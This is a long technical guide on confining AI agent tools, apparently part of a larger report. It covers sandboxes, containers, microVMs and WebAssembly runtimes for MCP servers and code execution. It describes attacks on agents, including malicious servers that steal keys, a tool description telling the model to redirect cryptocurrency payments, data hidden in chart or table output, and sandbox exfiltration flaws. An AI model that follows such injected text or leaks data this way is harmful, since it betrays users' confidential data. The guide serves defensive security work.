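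The largest study, Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), covers what tools do and how often people install them. It draws on 177,436 tools from 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, collected from GitHub and the MCP registry Smithery. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Human reviewers labelled a sample and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of usage over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute, where Stein works, reports the same trend in its summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, though one caption gives the starting figure as 24%.

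The study measures usage by downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. The registries record installations, not tool calls, so the study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine editing tools and one search tool, an installation adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only searches. The figures leave out remote servers and copies installed from a cache. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the npm downloads, so a few wrong labels could shift the result. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

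| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

The rise in action tools does not measure a rise in outside access, because editing a local file counts as action but needs no network, while web search counts as perception and does need one. Stein's measure of generality comes somewhat closer. It separates tools for a limited setting, such as one company's service, from tools for an unconstrained one, such as the open web. Tools for unconstrained settings grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. That group still includes some tools that could be closed off from outside access, such as those with general access to local files, and reviewers agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time.

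Stein attributes the growth mainly to tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. This matters for confinement because a browser tool is open-destination, and a tool that controls the desktop can usually open the browser too. But 85.7% of published tools work in a limited setting, where the user can often name the destination or do without one. A catalogue of MCP tools therefore makes confinement look easier than it will be for many developers, whose most-used tools may include a browser.

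## Run code without a network: the tool that is easiest to confine

A code-execution tool runs programs that the model writes. Agents use it for jobs such as averaging 5,000 figures, which a language model would probably get wrong if it answered directly. It is the standard example of a closed tool because the host can copy in everything it needs (a program, some data and perhaps a few packages of ready-made code) and collect everything it produces as text or files.

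Confinement is especially useful here because usually nobody reads the program before it runs. The model wrote it seconds earlier, perhaps after reading a web page with injected instructions, and the program may load packages by authors the user has never heard of.

### The life of one instance

Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a service that developers can add to their applications. Each request gets a new container unless the application asks for an earlier one. A container is a group of processes with its own files that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. A new container starts with Python and a fixed set of packages, and it holds no data from earlier requests. A KeyKOS factory gave the same assurance by building each new instance from the code that the factory's author had installed.

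The application uploads any input, such as a spreadsheet, and the service puts a copy in the container. The program can open files only in its own workspace. If it damages the spreadsheet, the user still has the original.

Anthropic's service runs programs in a container with no internet access. This removes the most important connection from every program, so nobody has to inspect each one for it. In KeyKOS, the user's factory had to search the author's factory for holes, meaning connections that could leak data.

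The program gets one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk space, and the service stops a call that runs too long. A KeyKOS user similarly supplied an instance's storage from their own space bank. Such limits keep a faulty or malicious program from using up the machine's resources, but they do little to keep data secret.

The program's printed output goes back to the model. Each command also gets an empty output folder, and when the command finishes, the service returns any files at the top level of that folder. Anything the program wrote elsewhere stays in the container. As in KeyKOS, the results go only to the caller.

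Newer versions of the service are harder to confine because they let code in the container call the application's other tools. If one of those tools sends email, the code can use it to send data out even though it has no network connection. The basic version only runs commands and edits files, so it is the better choice for confidential data.

Anthropic's service is looser than the test about destroying a confined instance. A container can last for 30 days. After about five minutes without activity, the service saves the container's state, and the application can reopen it by sending its identifier. This helps with an analysis that takes several days, but a malicious package could also keep Monday's spreadsheet and use it in Friday's run. An application can avoid this by leaving out the identifier, although the old container still holds the data until it expires. OpenAI's *Shell*, a similar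 service, lets developers delete a container as soon as the work is done. Google Cloud's *Code Execution* keeps a program's state for up to 14 days, and developers can change that period.

These containers all run on the provider's computers, so they protect the user's data from a package's author but not from the provider. The user has to trust the provider, as KeyKOS users have to trust the operating system.

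### Example: a salary spreadsheet

Suppose a personnel manager has a spreadsheet with the pay, sex, grade and length of service of 600 employees. The manager asks an agent whether women earn less than men who do similar work. The model selects a specialised statistics package whose author the company doesn't know.

The host starts a fresh container with the package already installed and no network access. It copies in the spreadsheet without the employees' names, which the calculation doesn't need. The model writes a short program that loads the spreadsheet, passes the figures to the package, and saves a table and a chart in the output folder. The host collects both files and destroys the container. The model reads the table and tells the manager that women earn 3% less than men of the same grade and length of service.

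Suppose the package is malicious. It has read all 600 salaries, and on an ordinary computer it could send them to its author within a second, but in the container the connection fails. The package can't read the manager's email or other documents, because they aren't in the container. It also can't change the original spreadsheet or save a copy for a later run.

It can still give a false answer, for example by reporting a gap of 0.3% instead of 3%. This is probably the most serious harm left, since the company might decide it has no problem to fix. The manager can ask the agent to repeat the calculation with a well-known package such as statsmodels, which Anthropic and Google Cloud both preinstall. The second calculation needs its own container, because a malicious package could alter the well-known package's files if they shared one.

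The package can also waste resources by running in a loop or filling the disk. The time and storage limits eventually stop this, but it still causes some delay and perhaps a small charge. Mining cryptocurrency would earn the package's author nothing, because the package couldn't report what it had found.

Finally, the package can hide data in its output. It could encode salaries in the last decimal places of the table or in slight colour differences in the chart. At first, the salaries reach only the manager, who already has them, but they leak if the manager publishes the chart or the model passes the table to a tool with network access.

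### The container behind claude.ai

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's chat service, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container that uses gVisor. This software handles most of a program's requests to the operating system so that they don't reach the machine's real kernel. The code has no access to the user's own file system. The container's files last for one session, so several tasks in a conversation can share them. A user who wants a fresh instance for a confidential task can start a new conversation.

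Anthropic reports that gVisor has been dependable and that the components Anthropic added have caused more trouble. In its most consequential incident, a network proxy it had built let files leave Claude Cowork, a desktop product, through an approved address. A container with no network doesn't need such a proxy, which is a good reason to remove network access where the job allows it.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote a short post, *How we contain Claude across products*, praising Anthropic's article for its detail. He often finds sandboxes too poorly documented for him to know how far to trust them.

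However, many claude.ai users do have some network access. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, the free and individual paid plans let code install packages from approved sources by default. New Enterprise organisations start with network access off. The help page gives two different defaults for the Team plan, off and package managers only, so an owner should check the setting. Owners can also allow particular domains or almost the whole internet.

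Anthropic tells organisations in a help page that turning off network access removes the risk that an attacker tricks Claude into sending data out of the sandbox. This is true for code in the container but not for the whole conversation, because connections to MCP servers keep working whatever the network setting, as the same page notes.

### What other products allow

Other companies' defaults vary widely, and OpenAI's differ by product. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* covers Codex cloud, its service for programming tasks. OpenAI also documents a separate sandbox for developers who build agents with its Agents API, which is still in beta. E2B rents out sandboxes for agents.

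| Product | Network access by default | Adding packages | Documentation dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code tool for developers | None | Not possible | September 2026 |
| claude.ai, free and individual plans | Approved package sources | Allowed | May 2026 |
| claude.ai, new Enterprise organisations | None | If an owner allows it | May 2026 |
| OpenAI's Shell | None | If an administrator and the developer both allow the source | May 2026 |
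| OpenAI's Codex cloud | Full during setup, then none | During setup | May 2026 |
| OpenAI's Agents API sandbox | Full | Before the agent starts | October 2026 |
| Google Cloud's Code Execution | None | Not possible | June 2026 |
| E2B's sandboxes | Full | Over the open internet | August 2026 |

The Agents API sandbox is the most relevant to tool servers, because it can run local MCP servers as well as the model's own code. Developers can turn off its network access or limit it to named hosts, and OpenAI turns it off in an example where an agent adds up three numbers. But MCP servers that use the standard streams currently require full network access, so developers can't use the sandbox to confine a third-party unit converter.

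Developers who use the code interpreter from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, must choose a public mode, a sandbox mode or a private network that they control, according to AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration*. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) showed that code in the sandbox mode could leak data through domain name lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into a network address, although AWS had advertised the mode as complete isolation. AWS closed this path in April 2026. ChatGPT's code container had a similar flaw until OpenAI fixed it in February, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). A setting that turns off the network is therefore worth testing before anyone relies on it for confidential data.

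### The package problem

Much of the demand for network access comes from the need to install packages. No provider can preinstall everything, and a chemist or an actuary may need a package that few other people use. Some users found the restriction annoying enough to work around it. Willison's 2024 post *pip install GPT* describes how he uploaded package files to ChatGPT by hand because its container couldn't download them. Nico Ritschel built a custom version of ChatGPT that fetched packages from the PyPI registry and delivered them to the container by a different route.

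ChatGPT later gained this ability itself. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) found that it could install Python and JavaScript packages and use them on files a user had uploaded, even on a free account. When he asked about 20 years of air quality in Los Angeles, it also found a public data file and downloaded it into the container. Anthropic gives similar reasons for allowing network access, and also cites access to live data and web services.

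A connection opened for downloads may also carry data out. GitHub is on the lists of approved sources for both claude.ai and Codex, and a malicious package could try to upload the salaries to its author's account there. Developers have several ways to avoid giving the container this kind of connection.

The simplest way to provide packages without a network is to preinstall a good selection. Google Cloud's sandbox has more than 100, including statsmodels, so it could handle an ordinary pay-gap calculation without downloading anything. It also includes several packages for making web requests, but these can't connect to anything. The user has to accept the provider's selection and versions, and preinstalled packages are not necessarily safe. BeyondTrust counts more than 270 third-party packages in AWS's code interpreter and points out that a compromised one could run malicious code as soon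 as a program loads it, so the network block is still needed even if the model never installs anything.

A local package mirror offers more choice by supplying copies of public packages from a server on the provider's or company's own network, so the container can install them without reaching the internet. ChatGPT's container used one when Willison tested it. The mirror is still a connection, and it has to be read-only. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found that containers from different accounts could exchange data through OpenAI's mirror. OpenAI has since shut that mirror down, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026).

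In KeyKOS, a writable connection to a shared mirror would have counted as a hole in confinement, but a restricted read-only key would have let a program fetch packages safely. A mirror should also hold its packages in advance, because if it fetches missing ones from the public registry on request, a program can send out a little data through the package names it requests.

The host can also download packages before any private data enters the container, as with the document converter's fonts. OpenAI does this in Codex cloud, where setup scripts have full internet access and the agent then starts with access off. A package can run its own code while it is being installed, so this order protects only data that arrives afterward. In the salary example, the host should install the statistics package in an empty container, cut off the network, and then copy in the spreadsheet.

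Sometimes the model needs another package halfway through an analysis. The host should then start a new container, install both packages, cut off the network and copy the spreadsheet in again. It shouldn't reconnect the old container, because the package already in it has read the salaries. Starting over may take a minute or two, but it works for any package that runs offline and doesn't require anyone to maintain a mirror.

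## Run a local server in a process sandbox, container or microVM

Unlike a hosted code runner, which has confinement built in, a third-party tool server is usually an ordinary program that runs with the user's permissions. To remove those permissions, the host has to start the server inside some form of isolation.

Four forms of confinement are in common use. They differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and network connections. A program that needs one of these makes a request called a system call, which the kernel allows or refuses.

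### Four levels of isolation

A process sandbox runs the server as an ordinary program, but the kernel follows a set of rules about which of its requests to refuse. On macOS, the usual tool is the built-in Seatbelt. On Linux, a common choice is bubblewrap, which limits the files the server can see and can also cut it off from the network. The server uses software already on the computer, so you don't need to download a separate system.

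A container uses similar kernel controls but has its own files, which come in an image, a package containing the server and the language runtime and libraries it needs. The server sees only the files in the image, unless the host adds a folder from the user's disk. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers still share the computer's kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them at once. Process sandboxes have the same weakness.

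gVisor, which the claude.ai container uses, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the server's system calls. It still relies on the host's operating system, and *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) therefore ranks its isolation below that of a full virtual machine.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel. Processor hardware keeps the microVM's memory separate from the host's. Amazon runs its Lambda service in Firecracker microVMs, and Kata Containers puts each container in its own virtual machine. A server that took over the microVM's kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn’t deserve root access* argues that such flaws are much harder to exploit because a hypervisor exposes far less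 code to attack than a full kernel. Stacklok makes microVM tools, so it has an interest in recommending them, but *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a rival process sandbox, also recommends microVMs for machines that run hostile programs for many customers.

The levels overlap on a Mac because macOS has no Linux kernel for a Linux container to share. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) lists several container sandboxes that run on Macs only inside a virtual machine supplied by Docker Desktop or a similar program. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel with each other but not with macOS.

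For confidentiality, closing the network matters more than choosing the strongest isolation level. A stronger level makes it harder for a server to break out, but it does not block a connection the host has left open. A server in a microVM with internet access can send a contract to the server's author as easily as a server with no isolation, while one in a process sandbox without network access would first have to find a flaw in the sandbox or the kernel. Isolation software also needs prompt updates, because every kind has had flaws. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that an early version of Anthropic's sandbox runtime did not properly enforce its network block.

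### Start-up time, memory and compatibility

Wang and Zheng give approximate start-up times as of May 2026. They benchmarked only their own sandbox, which started in about 6 milliseconds, and an ordinary installation of Docker, the most widely used container software. Their other figures are rough guides.

| Isolation | Approximate start-up time | Common reason a server fails |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (bubblewrap) | 30 ms | The rules leave out a folder it needs |
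| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | 300 ms | Its settings refer to files outside the container |
| gVisor | 200 ms | It needs a system call that gVisor lacks |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 100 ms | The computer doesn't support hardware virtualisation |

Firecracker's figure probably covers only the start of a bare microVM, before a language runtime and a tool server have loaded. Bühler and colleagues measured the time until an MCP server was ready to answer, which is closer to the delay a user would notice. Their Docker-based sandbox, AgentBox, added between 90 and 320 milliseconds on a MacBook and between 180 and 430 on a Linux machine, depending on the server. Once the server was running, AgentBox added less than a millisecond on average to reading a file or fetching a web page.

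These delays are small beside the model's response time. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts that response time at 0.5 to 3 seconds. It also reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and 20 to 40% to the time taken to read a file from start to finish. A closed tool makes no network connections, so only the slower reading affects it, and nobody would notice the difference for a PDF of a few megabytes.

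Memory matters more to someone who keeps many servers running. Stacklok estimates 50 to 100 MB for each microVM, so 20 of them would take 1 to 2 GB, not counting the tools' own memory. Containers use less because they don't run extra kernels. The host can also save memory by starting each server only when the model calls it, whether the server runs in a process sandbox, container or microVM.

Wang and Zheng found that Python, Node and common build tools ran unmodified in their process sandbox once given access to their temporary folders. gVisor supports fewer programs than Docker because it doesn't implement every system call. A container is a reasonable starting point for most tool servers, because the image includes the server's dependencies and the host can later run the same image under stronger isolation.

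### The procedure for a local server

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends that every MCP server run in a container or virtual machine and inherit no credentials or environment variables from the host. The security company Trend Micro's *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* (Oliveira and Fiser, 2025) gives a more detailed checklist. The procedure below combines this advice with the earlier test for confinement. It starts with no access and adds only what the tool needs to do its job.

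The user should first pin the image to one exact version by specifying its digest, a long number computed from the image's contents. Image names often end in a tag such as `latest`, which a publisher can move to different code at any time, whereas a digest always identifies the same image. Oliveira and Fiser found 746 MCP servers in public marketplaces whose code repositories had disappeared or become private. An attacker who registered an abandoned account name could publish malicious code at the old address. Pinning doesn't show that an image is harmless, but it prevents anyone from changing the code after the user has tested it.

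The host should download the image before the first call. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a container with three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready on a machine that had none of its files. Downloading and unpacking the part of the image that held the packages took 15.0 of those seconds.

The container should get only the environment variables the tool needs, which for a closed tool rarely include a credential. Its file system should be read-only, with a small temporary folder in memory for tools that need to write files. The host can add the document or folder that the call concerns, also read-only unless the tool has to change it. Oliveira and Fiser warn against ever adding the user's home folder or the Docker socket, a special file through which a program can control Docker.

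The server should also run without administrator rights inside the container. Many published images aren't configured this way. Oliveira and Fiser examined about 22,000 MCP repositories and found 5,414 with a Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. Only 1,276 of those set a user with few privileges, and most of the rest used the default, which is commonly the administrator. The host can choose a different user when it starts the container.

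For a closed tool, the network should be off. Other tools need a narrow connection instead.

Finally, the host should run at least a separate instance for each user, so that the server can't show one user's document to another. A fresh instance for each call is safer, because a local server usually runs for a whole session and can retain everything it receives in that time.

In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues built a text-recognition tool that kept data from earlier calls and added it to a later request to a permitted service. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which limits the destinations a server can contact, did not stop this in any trial. Without network access, the tool could not have sent the request, but it could still have hidden the earlier data in its result for another document, such as a press release that the agent then publishes.

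In a larger set of 153 attack runs, Aun and colleagues detected leaks in 51 when confined servers kept running between calls and in 15 when each call got a new process. Starting a new process for each call doesn't help when a single call includes both a confidential document and one meant for publication.

A new process took about 100 to 290 milliseconds per call in their tests. They reduced this to between 10 and 49 milliseconds for most calls by loading the tool once, in a process that never receives user data, then making a disposable copy of that process for each call. The method resembles the KeyKOS factory.

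### Why the server needs no network to be reached

A local server's standard input and output are usually two pipes, one-way channels that the kernel maintains between the server and the host. The pipes have no network address, so no other program can connect to them from outside, and they keep working when the container has no network. Docker passes data between the host's pipes and the server.

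A server that uses HTTP has to listen for connections, which exposes it to more than the host. Oliveira and Fiser describe a browser-control server, Playwright MCP, that by default listened on all the computer's network interfaces. They found nine copies exposed on the internet. They also ran their own copy in a container and requested a system file from it. The server returned one, but only from inside the container.

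A microVM has a separate kernel, so an ordinary pipe can't connect it to the host. Firecracker provides a virtual socket instead. According to *Tracekit Box*, this socket lets the host offer the virtual machine only selected channels. One such channel can carry the same messages as the pipes, and the microVM doesn't need a network card.

### Example: a PDF-to-text server

Suppose Ana installs a server whose only tool takes the path of a PDF and returns its text. She has downloaded the image and noted its digest. Many MCP hosts read a configuration file in the form below. The image name and folder are made up, and `DIGEST` stands for the 64 characters that identify the image.

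```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "pdf-to-text": {
      "command": "docker",
      "args": [
        "run", "-i", "--rm",
        "--pull=never",
        "--network=none",
        "--read-only",
        "--tmpfs=/tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=64m",
        "--mount=type=bind,src=/home/ana/pdf-inbox,dst=/work,readonly",
        "--env=HOME=/tmp",
        "--user=65534:65534",
        "--cap-drop=ALL",
        "--security-opt=no-new-privileges",
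        "--memory=512m",
        "--pids-limit=64",
        "--log-driver=none",
        "example/pdf-to-text@sha256:DIGEST"
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The `-i` option keeps standard input open for tool calls, and `--rm` deletes the container when the server exits. With `--pull=never`, Docker reports an error instead of downloading a missing image. The next three options turn off the network, make the container's files read-only and provide 64 MB of temporary space in memory.

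The server can see only one of Ana's folders, under the name `/work`, and can't change anything in it. Docker doesn't copy Ana's environment variables into the container, so the server gets the home folder named here and whatever the image defines. User 65534 has almost no rights by convention, so Ana has to make the PDFs readable to other users of the computer.

The `--cap-drop=ALL` option removes Linux capabilities, which are portions of the administrator's power and, unlike KeyKOS keys, don't refer to particular resources. The next option stops the server from regaining them by starting another program. The limits on memory and processes keep a faulty server from slowing the computer down. By default, Docker saves a program's output to a log on disk, which here would contain the text of every document, so `--log-driver=none` turns that off.

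Ana puts a lease in the folder and asks the agent when she can give notice. The model calls the tool with the path `/work/lease.pdf`. The server reads the file and returns the text, and the model finds the notice period. If the lease is a scan, the server also needs text-recognition software and its language data. The image has to contain both because the server can't download them later.

A malicious server could return a false date, but it couldn't send the lease to its author. The same protection applies if a benign server opens a malicious PDF. A PDF that exploited a bug in the server's PDF library would gain only the server's permissions, which don't include network access. The container doesn't block callbacks, because they travel through the same pipes as the results, so the host still has to decline any request for a model completion or for information from Ana.

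If Ana's host keeps servers running, this configuration gives her one container per session. The server can read every file in the folder throughout the session, so she should keep only the current job's documents there. A host's developer can restrict access further by running the same command for each call with a temporary folder that holds one PDF, as with the file converter described earlier. To use gVisor instead, Ana can install it and add `--runtime=runsc`. Stacklok's go-microvm library runs ordinary container images as microVMs, so a developer could also run the server in a microVM without rebuilding it.

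### What current products do

Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the restrictions also cover any programs a command starts. Sandboxed programs can reach the internet only through a local socket connected to a proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic built the runtime for Claude Code, its programming agent, after finding that users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as the number of requests increased. With the sandbox, Claude Code showed 84% fewer permission requests.

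That figure shows that confinement can make an agent less tiresome to use, but it doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevents. It is also weak evidence about MCP servers, since Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox as part of the tool that runs shell commands. The runtime can confine other programs too. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* describes a Python version of the same software, lists local MCP servers among its uses, and labels that version a research preview.

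Claude Code's sandbox blocks network access by default but allows commands to read files outside the project. That read access is too broad for a third-party tool server, which couldn't send a private key over the network but could put it in a result that the model might pass to another tool. Anyone who uses the runtime for a tool server should therefore restrict reading too. On Linux, they should also install an optional filter that, according to Anthropic's setup instructions, blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate.

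Docker offers a catalogue of containerised MCP servers and a toolkit that connects them to hosts through a single gateway. Docker's *Securing Model Context Protocol* (2025) suggests that tools' labels could set the container's limits, so that a tool labelled read-only would get a read-only file system. The host would then enforce the label instead of trusting it. However, the article's basic container example uses the `latest` tag and leaves the network on. This setup protects the user's files from the server, but the server can still send out any document the model passes to it.

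Stacklok's brood-box runs a coding agent inside a microVM and can connect it to servers deployed with ToolHive, an open-source platform for MCP servers. Those servers can still act outside the microVM, so Stacklok added profiles that limit which tools the agent may call. By default, the agent can call all of them. A stricter profile allows tools labelled read-only, but these can include web-fetch tools, and the profile relies on the tool author's label.

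In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the figure may not hold more widely. Respondents' complaints included the work of setting up a new environment and the difficulty of sharing files with it. A tool server needs less preparation than a coding agent because it usually does one job and needs only a few files.

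### What confinement blocks and breaks

Bühler and colleagues first tested AgentBox with a server they had written to steal an SSH key. Without a sandbox, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, it read the key but couldn't send it. With file access restricted too, it couldn't read the key.

In a later test of 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBox blocked all the attacks in eight and some in a ninth. The other five caused harm using only the access the sandbox allowed. One was a time server whose description told the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different server's tool. Another let an attacker misuse a database that the server needed to do its job. The results support using a sandbox against theft of files and data, but also show that it does little to stop text from misleading the model.

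A sandbox's effectiveness depends on its list of permissions. Bühler and colleagues report that server maintainers accepted 80.9% of the automatically written lists they reviewed, but most maintainers didn't reply, so the figure represents only 17 of 21 lists. Of the 48 lists that the researchers also wrote by hand, 20 differed from the automatic version in at least one entry. Most of the errors were missing permissions, which could stop part of a server from working.

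In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied tools that could return files outside their proper scope. For example, Anthropic's Git server accepted paths outside the user's project, so an attacker who influenced the model could make the server return the user's private keys. Anthropic has fixed this. For each case, the researchers checked that the attack worked without a sandbox, and that inside a Seatbelt sandbox the attack failed but an ordinary call still worked. They counted only cases that passed all these checks, and report 150. The study shows that confinement can stop such attacks without breaking the tool, but not how often it breaks tools.

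Aun and colleagues tested compatibility more directly by making 780 calls to four unmodified official MCP servers, which tell the time, fetch web pages, query databases and manage code histories. Apart from the clock reading, every call returned the same output with isolation as without it. Isolation raised the median time per call from between 1 and 18 milliseconds to between 39 and 110. The code-history server needed one adjustment, write access to a special file that discards anything written to it.

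Larger collections of servers also run in containers. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use tools, runs 36 servers from pinned images with mostly read-only files and restricted networks, and restarts them between tasks. Zhang and colleagues had to translate the file and program paths in servers' settings to make the servers work in their container. None of the studies cited here used a random sample of published servers, so the share that would fail under confinement remains uncertain. A user can check whether a particular server works under confinement by trying it on a few ordinary documents.

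### Why Anthropic moved local servers out of its virtual machine

Anthropic's experience with Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, is the best evidence against confining every local server. Cowork originally ran local MCP servers in a virtual machine along with the agent. Anthropic later moved them onto the user's computer, where they run like any other software the user installs. Company administrators decide which ones to allow. Code the agent writes still runs in the virtual machine.

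Anthropic's reasons were that servers inside the virtual machine were harder to audit, that updates to the virtual machine could break software the servers depended on, and that some servers had to work with other programs on the host computer, such as a local database.

The auditing problem affects any company that monitors its computers with security software, because that software can't monitor activity inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The host can record every tool call and result, since it handles them all, but not which files a server opens in between. A process sandbox may suit such a company better, because the server remains an ordinary process that the company's security software can monitor.

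Giving each server its own pinned image makes broken dependencies easier to avoid, because an update to one server doesn't change the libraries that another uses. However, when a library needs a security fix, someone has to update every image that includes it.

Some tools are harder to confine because they need access to other local programs. A server that controls a desktop application must be able to reach that application, and if the application has network access, the server may be able to send data out through it. A PDF converter or calculator doesn't need to reach other programs. Anthropic had to support whatever servers its customers chose, and one rule for all of them would have broken some. A host could instead confine local servers by default and let the user or an administrator exempt the ones that can't work that way.

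## Run tools as WebAssembly components or in other capability-based runtimes

WebAssembly is a binary program format that browser makers designed for web pages and that now also runs outside browsers. A WebAssembly program can only compute until its runtime, the software that runs it, gives it functions to call, much as KeyKOS programs depended on their keys. A container instead takes powers away from a program that would otherwise have all of the user's. A host can also read a WebAssembly tool's list of powers before running it.

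### How a component gets its powers

An ordinary program opens a file by making a system call, but WebAssembly has no instruction for system calls. *Security*, a page in the documentation for the widely used runtime Wasmtime, explains that a WebAssembly program interacts with the outside only through imports, which are functions that must be supplied to it, and exports, which are functions it offers to callers. The runtime also confines the program to its own block of memory, so it can't read the host's data directly.

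A component is a WebAssembly program packaged with a typed description of its imports and exports. Many components use the WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of imports for files, network connections, environment variables, clocks and random numbers. When the host starts a component, the runtime connects each import to a function that implements it. If any import has no such function, the component doesn't start. To deny access but still let the component start, the host can supply a function that always returns an error.

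The version of WASI affects how much a host can learn about a program before running it. According to WASI's *Security*, programs for the first version, P1, import one general set of functions, and their powers depend on which folders and other resources the host opens for them at start-up. The host can therefore learn little from a P1 program's import list. In P2, each power is a separate import visible in the file. P3 keeps this arrangement but simplifies networking, so a component no longer has to pass a network handle to every call that opens a connection. The host still decides whether the component has network access.

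### Reading the imports before the tool runs

Developers describe components in a small language called WIT (WebAssembly Interface Types). A WIT "world" lists everything a component imports and exports. The example below defines worlds for two imaginary unit converters.

```wit
package example:units;

interface converter {
  convert: func(amount: f64, source-unit: string, target-unit: string)
    -> result<f64, string>;
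}

world offline-converter {
  export converter;
}

world online-converter {
  import wasi:filesystem/types@0.2.0;
  import wasi:http/outgoing-handler@0.2.0;
  export converter;
}
```

Both converters offer the same function. The offline one imports nothing, so it cannot open a file or send a web request, whatever its code contains. *WIT Worlds*, from the Bytecode Alliance, which maintains Wasmtime, makes the same point about a parser for search patterns. The online converter's import list shows that it could use the network, but not whether it has a good reason to, such as fetching exchange rates.

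The host should read the imports from the compiled component, because build tools can add some that the author's WIT file doesn't mention. The command `wasm-tools component wit` prints the compiled component's imports. Microsoft's *Core Concepts* gives an example WIT file for a weather component with no imports, although a real weather tool would need the network.

In Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2024), a chat archive, the developer Lann Martin explains that running this command on a core module, an earlier stage of the build, prints the world with nothing removed. Another developer there found that a build tool had removed unused WASI imports from one project but not from another. The list may therefore include powers the tool never uses, but it can't omit one the tool does use.

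### Where the likeness to KeyKOS fails

In the patent reproduced in RPX's *Computer security system*, a user could ask whether a KeyKOS factory held any keys other than read-only keys and those in an agreed set. A host can check a component's imports the same way, for example by rejecting any component that imports anything other than clocks and random numbers. Neither check requires the source code, so both work for proprietary tools.

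Components are easier to check in one respect, because a component file lists only the names and types of the functions it needs, while a KeyKOS factory could arrive with live keys to its author's own objects. Whoever starts the component chooses what to connect to each name.

An import's name doesn't show what the function behind it does. An import called `log` could write to memory that the host later discards, or it could send each message to a website. Bytecode Alliance notes that another component can also supply an import. A converter that imports only `log` might get it from a second component that imports the network, and could then leak data by logging it. The host has to trace each import to its supplier, and each supplier's imports in turn, until it reaches functions that the user trusts. Lampson's relaxed rule requires the same of any program that a confined program calls.

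Some standard imports can also do more than their names suggest. A component allowed to print text to a terminal can print control sequences, which make some terminals write files or run commands. Wasmtime now replaces these sequences with harmless text when the output goes to a terminal. An import for environment variables exposes whatever the host puts in them, including any passwords. An import for a key-value store can let a component keep data after the call ends.

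In February 2026, the Wasmtime runtime gained limits on how much host memory a program can use up, for instance by requesting too many random bytes, according to NewReleases' *github bytecodealliance/wasmtime v41.0.4* (2026), a copy of the release notes. The limits are off by default. Without them, a malicious tool could slow or crash the host, though it could not send data out this way.

### Microsoft's Wassette

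Wassette is an open-source MCP server from Microsoft that runs third-party code as WebAssembly components in the Wasmtime sandbox. The host connects to Wassette as it would to any local server.

Microsoft's launch post demonstrates Wassette with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that could tell the date but not the time. The user asks Copilot to load a time component from an online registry of the kind that also holds container images. Copilot shows the component's address and waits for the user to confirm. Wassette then downloads and compiles the component, reads its interface, and turns each exported function into an MCP tool. It converts the function's parameter types into the schema that MCP requires and changes the function's name, so `example:weather/weather-api#get-weather` becomes `example_weather_weather_api_get_weather`.

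The address in Wassette's demonstration ends in the tag `latest`, which can be moved to a different version, but Wassette can also load a component from disk. A user can therefore download a component once, check its imports and keep using that copy.

The component is a collection of functions and has no MCP connection of its own, so it can't ask the host for a model completion or show the user a form. Microsoft's *What is Wassette?*, an older manual, shows Wassette creating a new instance for each tool call and applying the component's permissions to it. This arrangement passes the earlier test for confinement if the component has no permissions.

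Wassette denies access to files, the network and environment variables by default. The user can then grant one folder or one network host at a time. If Ana had her PDF reader and a currency converter as components, she could enter these commands:

```sh
wassette permission grant storage pdf-to-text fs:///home/ana/pdf-inbox --access read
wassette permission grant network exchange-rates api.example.com
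```

The PDF reader could then read only one folder, without changing it, and the currency converter could contact only one host. In an example from Microsoft's post, Copilot asks the user to allow `opensource.microsoft.com` before a web-fetch component can fetch an article from that site, and other sites stay blocked.

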